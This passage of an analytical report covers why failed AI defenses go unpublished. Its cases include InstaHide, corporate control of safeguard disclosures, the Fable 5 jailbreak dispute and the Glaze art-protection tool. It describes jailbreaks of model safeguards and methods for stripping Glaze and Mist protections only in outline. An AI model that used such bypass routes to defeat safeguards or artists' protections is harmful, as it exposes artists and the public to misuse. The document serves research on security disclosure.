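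Testing defenses for language models also takes more resources than testing defenses for image classifiers did. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that outsiders broke more than 50 defenses from leading machine learning conferences in the image classifier period. They doubt that the same will happen with language models, because the models are expensive to run, automated attacks on them are inefficient, and a good adaptive test takes a lot of human work. They expect many researchers to lack either the resources or the incentive to do this testing.

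Nasr's group broke twelve defenses in one set of tests in October 2025. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the group included researchers from the largest AI companies and could offer prize money to human attackers, resources that few university groups could match. AI agents that write attacks may eventually make such tests cheap, but the published evidence for this so far concerns image defenses.

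Another problem is that commercial models change. Schwinn and colleagues describe some that became resistant to a published attack soon after it appeared. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that attack. A researcher may spend months testing a version that no longer exists by the time the paper comes out.

Finally, critics risk making enemies. One physicist told Springer Nature of losing a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. A social scientist described tension with a group promoting a measure that had repeatedly produced null results. Few of the 1,228 survey respondents who had published a null result in a journal reported such harm; 6% said that it had hurt their career, and 20% that it had helped. But these figures leave out researchers who didn't publish, probably including those with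 the most to fear from a powerful colleague.

### The InstaHide dispute

A 2020 dispute shows how awkward it can be for both sides when researchers publicly break a defense. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for several organizations, such as hospitals, to train a model together without revealing their private images. InstaHide mixes each private image with several others and then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values, so the result looks like noise. It barely reduced the model's accuracy and added little computing time, whereas methods with a mathematical guarantee of privacy usually do much worse on both.

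The inventors later released encoded versions of 100 images and publicly challenged anyone to recover the originals. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *An Attack on InstaHide*, recovered them with two attacks, one on the scheme itself and one that exploited a weak random number generator in the challenge's code.

The attackers sent InstaHide's inventors a draft of their paper on November 3, 2020, and posted the paper publicly on November 10. The inventors responded in a blog post on November 11 or 12. In the first days of December, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, an international competition for solutions to major problems in information technology. On December 5 Carlini published *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020), a long criticism of the award that gives most of these dates and complains, among other things, that the inventors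 had not withdrawn their entry.

On December 7 he added an update saying that the inventors had told him they had disclosed the attack to the prize committee, which made the award with full knowledge of it. On December 22, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020), an article from the inventors' university, still described InstaHide as a method that may let computers learn from data without compromising privacy.

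The inventors disputed that InstaHide was useless. Sanjeev Arora, the senior author, wrote that it "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a widely used encryption method. The inventors argued that the main attack needed many encoded copies of each image and would probably fail if users made only a few. They added that an attacker would never see the encoded images in the more typical use, and that an attack requiring hours on powerful computers was too expensive to be a realistic threat. Carlini replied that renting the computers for those hours would cost less than $20, and that the inventors had not mentioned such modest aims until after the attack.

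Later work partly supported both sides. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that a simple change, randomly altering the images before mixing them, defeats the original attack. But it also presents a new attack that breaks the modified version.

Vague claims help keep failures out of the record, whether or not anyone intends this. Carlini's most serious complaint about the InstaHide paper was that it never defined privacy. No experiment could clearly have proved the inventors wrong until they released the challenge, four months after they first presented the scheme.

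InstaHide won an award even though a published attack had already broken it, so the case is better evidence about rewards than about hidden failures. The attack came out within weeks, and the inventors' own *InstaHide Challenge* page lists it. It also took a confident critic to object. Carlini had planned to say nothing beyond the attack paper, and someone at the start of a career might well have kept to that plan. When he did write, he took care to praise the first author, a doctoral student, for careful experiments and clear code.

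### Do attacks already get too much credit?

Some researchers think the field has the opposite problem and pays too much attention to failures. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026), Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. In another set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15.

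Zhang argues that attack papers face an easier test. An attack has to work only once, perhaps against one version of one model in favorable conditions. Some attacks that reconstruct private training data, for example, work best when the model processes a single example at a time, which is unusual in practice. A defense is supposed to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models much less useful. Researchers can also develop attacks in a university laboratory, while a serious defense may require changes to hardware or to a whole product. Companies often keep their good defenses secret, so defenders look less successful in the literature than they are.

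*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports an even larger imbalance in research on attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. It counted 21 papers on these attacks and 4 on defenses against them at two major security conferences in 2023. It also describes a defense that a leading machine learning conference rejected in 2020 because the reviewers suspected a familiar weakness. The defense's developers had already tried an adaptive attack and asked the reviewers how to design a better one, but got no answer. Other researchers worry that reviewers are too lenient, as in the later dispute over an image defense called Sabre.

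Zhang's ratio of attacks to defenses depends heavily on which reviews are included. If we add up the counts for the 16 reviews, including papers that appear in more than one, the ratio is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 if we leave out one review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses. It rises to 1.92 if we instead leave out one review of defenses with mathematical guarantees, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect what the reviewers chose to cite and may not match the field's total output.

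The balance between attacks and defenses also varies by community. Among the cited papers from the four main security conferences, attacks outnumber defenses by at least roughly two to one. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general machine learning conferences, defenses are slightly more common than attacks. If attacks get too much credit, they seem to get it mainly in security and computer vision.

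Zhang also considers the objection that a young field should produce more attacks than defenses, because researchers need to understand threats before they can defend against them. He answers that some kinds of attack are now well understood, yet the gap in the cited papers widened from 2017 to 2022, when it should have been closing. This is a fair point about the older topics, but it is less convincing for AI agents, which are so new that people are still discovering how they fail.

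Even if Zhang is right, researchers may still not report their own failures. He counted any paper that mainly presented or improved a way of exploiting a weakness, including in models with no defense, so most of the attack papers in his count don't report broken defenses. An attack paper is also a positive result for its writers, because their method worked. The same preference for methods that work leads reviewers to favor successful attacks over failed defenses and discourages attackers from reporting defenses they could not break.

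Zhang's complaint may help explain why so few failed defenses are published. If reviewers hold defenses to a very strict standard, more will fall short and researchers will have more failures to abandon. That isn't necessarily an argument for a lower standard, because a conference could still refuse to call a weak defense a success but publish a good account of why it failed.

### When a negative result is worth reading

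Karl and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, that many failed experiments deserve to be forgotten. A method may have failed because its inventors chose poor settings, tried it on the wrong problem or made a programming mistake, in which case we learn little about the method from its failure. They reply that positive results can also come from lucky settings and hand-picked tests, and that reviewers should reject bad experiments whatever the outcome.

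Careless testing is more likely to make a bad defense look good than to make a good one look bad. Researchers conclude that a defense works when attacks on it fail, but attacks often fail because someone ran them badly. If an attack succeeds and researchers report that the defense doesn't work, other people can usually check by running the attack again.

However, a successful attack proves only that one version of a defense failed. One attack on InstaHide exploited the random number generator, exposing a mistake that the inventors could fix quickly. The other broke the scheme itself, and only that attack was evidence against the idea of hiding images by mixing them. A group reporting its own failed defense has to give readers enough information to tell whether the idea failed or only the implementation.

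The size of the test also matters. Suppose a group tries a new filter on 40 attacks and finds that 55% succeed, while 60% of another 40 succeed without the filter. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from the filter making things 17 percentage points worse to making them 27 points better, so the group can't tell whether the filter hurts, hardly helps, or helps a lot. If it got the same percentages with 2,000 attacks on each side, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points better, and other researchers could reasonably conclude that the filter isn't worth much against these attacks.

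AI researchers can often use large samples. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that most AI experiments do not need human volunteers, whose scarcity limits the size of studies in psychology and medicine. Adaptive attacks are harder to run in large numbers, because each one can take a lot of computing or skilled work.

A useful report of a failed defense would therefore state the threat model, describe the attacks and give their success rate with no defense. It would also give the number of versions the group tried and how much each reduced the model's ordinary usefulness. Karl and colleagues would add open, well-written code and a serious attempt to explain the failure, or at least questions that might lead others to an explanation. They also want the failure to be surprising, since there is little point in a long paper about an idea that no expert expected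 to work.

That last condition makes sense for a conference with limited space, but it would not help anyone estimate how often defenses fail. If conferences publish only surprising failures, the record will still leave out the ordinary ones, which are probably far more common. A brief entry for every defense tried would be more useful for counting failures than a few excellent papers. An entry with only the idea, the test and the outcome would take an hour to write instead of months, though readers would learn little from it about why the defense failed.

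AI assistants could become a new source of unreliable negative results. A team that relied on one to build a defense might blame the idea for a failure caused by the assistant's poor implementation.

The shortage of published failures could also affect AI systems that do research, because they learn from the scientific literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature with few failed experiments gives them too few examples of ideas that turned out to be wrong. An assistant trained on it might keep proposing defenses that several groups have already tried and dropped. This is plausible, but it would take an experiment to find out how large the effect is.

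### Where researchers can publish failures

A few venues invite negative results, and Karl and colleagues described the main ones in 2024. The *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshop at NeurIPS was still active, and its 2023 meeting covered failures of the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Language processing researchers had their own workshop, *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*. An online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had published little in recent years. A computing society published a special issue on unexpected results in the early 2010s, but no second issue followed.

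Few people use these outlets compared with the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that two related efforts, a NeurIPS workshop on preregistration held in 2020 and 2021 and a yearly challenge to reproduce published results, also attracted few submissions by that standard. Many researchers may not know that such places exist, as only 15% of Springer Nature's respondents could think of a journal that encourages null results. A workshop paper also usually counts for less than a conference paper in university hiring, so these venues give researchers somewhere to publish but do little about the lack of reward.

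None of these venues is specifically for defenses. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes an AI safety journal that deliberately accepts negative and neutral results, ideally linked to a public register of planned experiments. Researchers would then know from the start that they could publish whatever they found. One expected benefit is that people could see what others had already tried before choosing a project.

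Karl and colleagues also suggest that researchers who publish a successful method could add a short section or appendix on what they had tried before it, which would require no new venue. A well-known 2018 paper on recognizing objects in pictures did this, and the organizers of a 2022 contest on identifying wild animals encouraged participants to do the same. These researchers already have a positive result, so they lose little by admitting the earlier failures. Karl and colleagues would not have reviewers give extra credit for such sections, because some authors might then invent failures. The sections would reveal failures that came before a success, but a group that never found a working defense would still have no paper to add one to.

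## How can companies keep a safeguard's failure out of print?

A university group that drops a failed defense usually doesn't write it up. A company has more ways to keep a failure quiet because it employs many of the people who could report it, signs contracts with others, and controls access to the product. It is fairly easy to show that companies have these powers, but much harder to show that a company has used them to hide a particular failure. Some of the evidence comes from companies' own rules and statements, some comes from anonymous staff, and some is only inference from what companies stand to gain.

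### Internal review of papers

The best-known allegation concerns Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish research. Some papers now had to wait six months and needed several approvals, according to a summary of that report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

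The Financial Times also cited a person close to DeepMind, who said that the lab does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. Both the accusation and the reply come from people the newspaper did not name. The accusation also covers more than safeguard failures, since a lab could suppress an unflattering comparison with a rival and still publish its broken safeguards. DeepMind researchers have published such a failure at least once, when they co-wrote the study by Nasr and colleagues that broke Google's own Model Armor filter.

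### Confidential bounties

OpenAI pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks that would get its models to help with biological weapons. In August, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat GPT-5's safeguards on ten test questions with a single prompt. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The same clause appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

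This clause bars participants from announcing a success, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has beaten the safeguard unless OpenAI tells them. That doesn't mean OpenAI has hidden a success. The company describes the program as a way to strengthen its safeguards, and the reason for secrecy is obvious, since a working prompt could help someone make a weapon.

But the clause covers "findings" as well as prompts, so it seems to cover even the fact that someone succeeded, though that fact would help an attacker very little. Other testers have published that much. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Readers can learn a good deal from that number without seeing the jailbreak. Contracts with outside evaluators raise the same problem, and the evaluators'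 rights to publish vary by company.

### Account bans and legal threats

Testers who never sign a contract still have to accept a product's terms of service. These terms often forbid bypassing safeguards, which testers have to do, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries.

The film artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus described such a case in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Southen had shown that the image generator Midjourney produced close copies of frames from well-known films. By their account, Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results, and again after he opened a new account and posted more. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, because a company enforcing its rules evenhandedly might have done the same. Companies have good reason to ban people who repeatedly attack their safeguards, but they often can't tell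 testers from attackers, and they may be less willing to assume good intentions when a tester has just embarrassed them.

A company can also use its terms of use against a critic in court. In February 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times, which was suing it for copyright infringement, of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke those terms. The newspaper replied that it had used the product only to look for evidence of copying.

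US copyright law adds a further risk. It generally forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but makes an exception for good-faith security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined researchers' request to add an exception for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behavior. The Office acknowledged that the research mattered but concluded that the main obstacles were terms of service and account bans, which an exception to this law would not remove. The decision didn't make such testing illegal, but it left testers unsure of their legal position, and the risk of a lawsuit may deter a graduate student.

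Companies can reduce the fear of legal action by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to take such action against people who test in good faith. An earlier Anthropic reporting program, since replaced (Anthropic, 2026), used the general safe harbor of HackerOne, a site that handles such reports for many companies. But a safe harbor protects only people who follow the program's rules, which may require confidentiality. Some researchers have proposed broader legal protection.

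### What system cards leave out

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a safety report called a system card or model card. The company chooses which results to include, so it can mislead readers even if every number in the report is correct.

If a card reports that a model gave useful help with 5% of dangerous requests, readers also need to know how often it would have helped without safeguards. If that rate is 6%, the model mostly lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the safeguards hardly matter. If it is 90%, the model's safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and anyone who gets past them has a dangerous assistant. Readers also need to know whether the 5% came from plain requests or from adaptive attacks.

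In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked which companies had published safety test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, which gives some idea of the underlying danger, but had not published results with the safeguards in place. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

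Bowen and colleagues then tried to measure both for four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three with less than 15%. So o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge, and only the second test showed a difference between them. The researchers stress that this was a demonstration and not a formal safety evaluation.

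All of these models are now old, and at least one company has since reported more. Anthropic's February 2026 figures on prompt injection for Claude Opus 4.6 covered the model both with and without safeguards. In the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic also disclosed a jailbreak by the UK institute. According to CNAS, the institute had built it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A few days after the release, Anthropic defended the model in a public statement, citing thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the institute, and saying that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The statement did not mention the institute's jailbreak. Both documents can be accurate, because a jailbreak may work without being universal, but people who read only the statement would have got a more favorable impression of the model's safeguards.

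A company can also publish the card late. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a card. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but the report had not appeared a week later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

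The delay is well documented, but it would be speculation to say that Google delayed the card because the results were bad. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) makes a more general argument of this kind, comparing AI companies to the tobacco firms that spent decades casting doubt on the harms of smoking. Companies that profit from a product do have a motive to hide its dangers, and Hiscott is right that AI companies carry out much of the research on their own products. But a motive isn't evidence that anyone acted on it, and Hiscott grants that some leading figures in AI openly discuss the risks of what they are building. Internal documents eventually proved that the tobacco firms had concealed what they knew, but nothing comparable has come out about AI safeguards.

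### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 a leading AI model was off the market for almost three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, meant for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

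Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. One of its unnamed sources said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* notes that the company did not confirm having tested the models. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the flaw.

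On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic maintained that the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, the company said that the technique had uncovered a few simple, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it had given the same task to at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them had produced the same demonstration.

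Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and appears to have been the only outside expert to do so. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had only got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that blocking this would make the model worse for defenders. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the report, so their support shows what they thought of the policy but is little evidence about the flaw.

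Officials mostly criticized how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, said publicly that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak (*US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Someone at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and had not explained the threat.

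Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because neither Amazon nor Anthropic had published the report. The available evidence suggests that the flaw was real but small. The technique got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but an attacker could apparently have got the same result from a weaker model. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, though, including the claim that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

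The new filter that Anthropic trained to stop the technique also blocks more harmless coding requests, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. Bove points out that the company was preparing to go public and had strong commercial reasons to end the standoff, so these promises are not an admission that the flaw was serious.

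### How penalties affect reporting

Suppose a company finds a flaw in its own safeguard, and someone else will expose it later with probability *p*. Admitting the flaw now would cost the company *L*, and getting caught after hiding it would cost *H*. A company that cares only about money will admit the flaw only if *L* < *pH*. With a 25% chance of exposure, getting caught would have to cost more than four times as much as admitting the flaw. If the government shuts down the product either way, *L* and *H* may be about equal, and hiding the flaw is cheaper unless exposure is certain.

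Companies care about their users and reputations, and an unfixed flaw can do damage that costs far more than a shutdown. But if they face the same punishment no matter who reports a flaw, they have less reason to report their own and more reason to limit outside testing or demand confidentiality from testers.

The administration's supporters could reply that the government punished Anthropic for how it responded to the flaw, not for the flaw itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. If other companies believe that, they have a reason to repair flaws faster. But the government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant punishment or how quickly a company must act, so companies could easily conclude instead that it is safer to keep flaws secret.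 Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export controls on AI models may sometimes be justified, asked for "clear rules and consistent standards" (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

The episode may also discourage outside experts. An administration source dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that her involvement may have worsened relations with the White House. Kahn also wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the flaw. The timing matters because in coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed delay. If competitors learn that they can get a product shut down by going straight to officials, developers will have less reason to trust anyone who offers to test their models.

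According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts worried instead that companies would avoid this kind of trouble by removing abilities that defenders need, such as finding vulnerabilities.

Reporting continued after the shutdown. Anthropic invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, and in July FAR.AI published its attempts to break the model. But these reports can't show whether the penalty led any company to keep quiet about a flaw, because nobody outside that company would know.

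### Telling delay from suppression

Companies often have good reasons to delay publishing a failure. Until the flaw is fixed, a published jailbreak can help anyone who copies it, and it could hurt people who don't even use the product. It may also work on other companies' models, and those companies need time to prepare. Repairs take time too. Anthropic had a new filter ready within 18 days, but it was working under unusual pressure.

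Anthropic has built this reasoning into a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

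This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it lets a company lower a jailbreak's score by persuading the person who found it to keep quiet. Anyone using the scale to decide what to publish should therefore leave out that last measure.

The same scale also suggests that the case for secrecy usually weakens with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find Log4Shell, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

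A legitimate delay should therefore have a fixed end date. The company should also announce that it is withholding something, so that people don't mistake silence for a clean result. Someone other than the seller should decide whether to extend the delay, since the seller gains from every extra month. The main cases above compare with these conditions as follows.

| Case | Fixed deadline | Public notice | Who decides |
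|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's paper review, as former staff described it | Six months for some papers | None reported | DeepMind |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | None in the published disclosure rule | Of the rule, but not of individual findings | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report | None, only "forthcoming" | Yes, when a reporter asked | Google |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | None announced | Only after the government acted | Amazon and Anthropic |

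None of them meets all three conditions. That isn't proof of suppression, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

A suitable outsider to decide whether to disclose a flaw is hard to find. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce reported jailbreaks, rate their severity and authorize public disclosure. This would take the decision away from the seller, but the proposal sets no deadline. The government also has its own interests. It was already in conflict with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models when it imposed the export controls, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. An independent evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish might do better.

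Publication should go ahead at the deadline unless whoever decides gives a public reason for extending it. Some jailbreaks may still be too dangerous to publish after a year, particularly if they involve biological weapons and nobody has found a fix. The company could then keep the prompt secret but still report that the safeguard failed, along with the threat model and the attack success rate.

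## Why do people keep using defenses that have been shown to fail?

Publishing a defense's failure doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on it. Artists kept downloading Glaze, a free program meant to stop image generators from copying their style, after several research groups showed how to get around it. Teachers kept using programs for detecting AI-written text after OpenAI withdrew its own detector for being too inaccurate. Few of these users are security specialists, but some may have good reasons to keep using these tools.

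### What Glaze is supposed to do

A forger usually copies an artist's style by fine-tuning an existing image generator, which means training it a little further on samples of the artist's work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 pictures can be enough, and that the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did this to the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away. Independent artists find most of their customers by posting samples online, so they can hardly avoid giving forgers material.

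Artists use Glaze, which a University of Chicago laboratory released in March 2023, to alter their pictures slightly before posting them. An image generator converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which describe its style among other things. Glaze picks a different style and searches for a change that moves the picture's features toward that style but is small enough that people hardly notice it. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks the same to a person but resembles a modern abstract painting to the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model on such pictures to imitate the artist therefore teaches it the wrong style.

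This uses the adversarial example from image classification as a defense. The artist is now the defender, and the forger who wants to undo the change is the attacker.

The first tests looked very good. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 members of the art community and asked 151 of them to take part in a longer follow-up. Of the artists surveyed, 93% rated the protection successful, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the art. When an artist had treated only a quarter of their online work, 87% still rated the protection successful. The reported success rate stayed above 85% when the forger tried various countermeasures.

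### The 2024 test

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the second of which was designed to prevent fake pictures of real people. The researchers tried each tool against a forger who ignored the protection and against four methods of getting around it, fifteen scenarios in all. The methods mostly used ordinary image-processing software that predated the tools.

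They ran every scenario on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model on 18 protected pictures and had it produce images for ten prompts. Raters hired online then compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. Five raters judged each pair for quality, and five judged how well it matched the artist's style.

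The success rate in this study is the share of judgments in which the rater preferred the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% means protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly. The most effective of the four methods had a median success rate above 40% for all three tools.

Glaze's protection was weaker than expected even when the forger didn't try to bypass it. Raters preferred the image made from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate from the original Glaze study that the figure should be at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small variations in the fine-tuning software. They used a popular script not designed to defeat Glaze, and the original study used a different one. This may be the most worrying result for artists, because they can't control which software a forger uses.

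The test also addressed two objections that Glaze's developers had raised to IMPRESS, an attack on Glaze that another group published in 2023. They said that the IMPRESS evaluation relied on automated scores instead of human judges, and that the attack worked poorly on contemporary artists, whose work the model had hardly been trained on. Hönig and colleagues used human raters, and their best method did about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

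They also considered a forger who tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each request. For most artists, the raters found these forgeries from Glaze-protected art as good as those from unprotected art. The comparison favors the forger, because only one forgery per request was made from unprotected art.

The tools protected some artists much better than others. Forgers had the least success imitating artists whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures, so the model's limitations may have protected those artists more than the tool did. None of the tools lets artists check how vulnerable they are.

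Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge the images, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. A few acknowledged that the methods worked on their own styles, though too few for a statistical result. The reluctant artists may not have wanted to help discredit a tool they valued, or they may have distrusted a team that included a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes image generators.

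The two studies relied on very different judges. Professional artists probably notice flaws in a forgery that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues reply that most art buyers aren't artists, so a forgery that satisfies ordinary viewers can still take work from an artist. Several artists in the original Glaze survey had similarly said that they could spot the differences but doubted that the public would.

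### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about the attacks before publishing. The Glaze team confirmed that the best attack had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and announced version 2.1, which it had adjusted to resist that attack.

The team argued that the method removes Glaze's changes only by discarding part of the picture and using an AI model to estimate what was there, so a forger who removes more of the protection also loses more of the original style. The team also said that art with flat colors and smooth surfaces is the most vulnerable, while faces and heavily textured or high-contrast work suffer the most damage.

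The team first tested its defense against its own version of the attack. When the attackers shared their code, the team added results from it and acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better images. For version 2.1, the team showed example pictures of detailed photographs, highly textured art, and art with smoother colors. It gave no success rate and did not use independent raters, so the examples can't be compared with the figures of 30% and 40% for the older version. The examples show that the update helps with some pictures, but artists can't tell from them how often it does.

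### LightShed and ordinary image generators

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that detects protective changes to images, estimates what they were and subtracts them. The researchers trained it on examples from the public tools. One of these tools, Nightshade, a companion to Glaze from the same laboratory, is meant to damage models that train on an artist's work by teaching them to confuse unrelated things. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed detected images protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection.

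The 99.98% figure is for detecting Nightshade, not for how well a forger could copy a Glaze user's style. Detection alone might even suit many artists, because a company could use it to leave their pictures out of its training data, as they want. The harm comes from removing the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed also reconstructs Glaze's changes accurately, because the changes such tools make are more regular than the pictures themselves, so a program can learn to tell the two apart.

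LightShed works better against some protections than others. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that it did not effectively remove Mist's protection. In more than 85% of comparisons, raters preferred images made from unprotected pictures to images made from pictures that LightShed had cleaned. The study was small, with 15 raters looking at images of cats, and Pleimling and colleagues were promoting their own method. But Murtuza Jadliwala was also an author of the LightShed paper, so we can't dismiss the criticism as an attack from a rival group.

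Their own method is a greater threat to artists because it takes no special skill. They gave protected pictures to general-purpause image generators with a short written request to clean them up. This removed or weakened the protection across eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, including Mist, watermarks and defenses against faked faces. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator on pictures protected by Mist, raters thought more than 80% of the time that the final images fitted the request better than images from unprotected pictures.

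They also tried to strengthen a defense against faked faces by building their attack into the process that creates the protection. They started with 17 pictures on which the attack had worked every time, and it still worked on 83% of them. More capable image generators were generally better at removing protection, so this kind of attack will probably become easier as generators improve.

### Why an update can't protect old pictures

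When a company repairs a chatbot's filter, the next attacker faces the repaired version, but an artist can't repair a picture that a forger has already saved. If the artist posts a newly protected copy, the forger will use the old one, which online archives may also keep available to other forgers.

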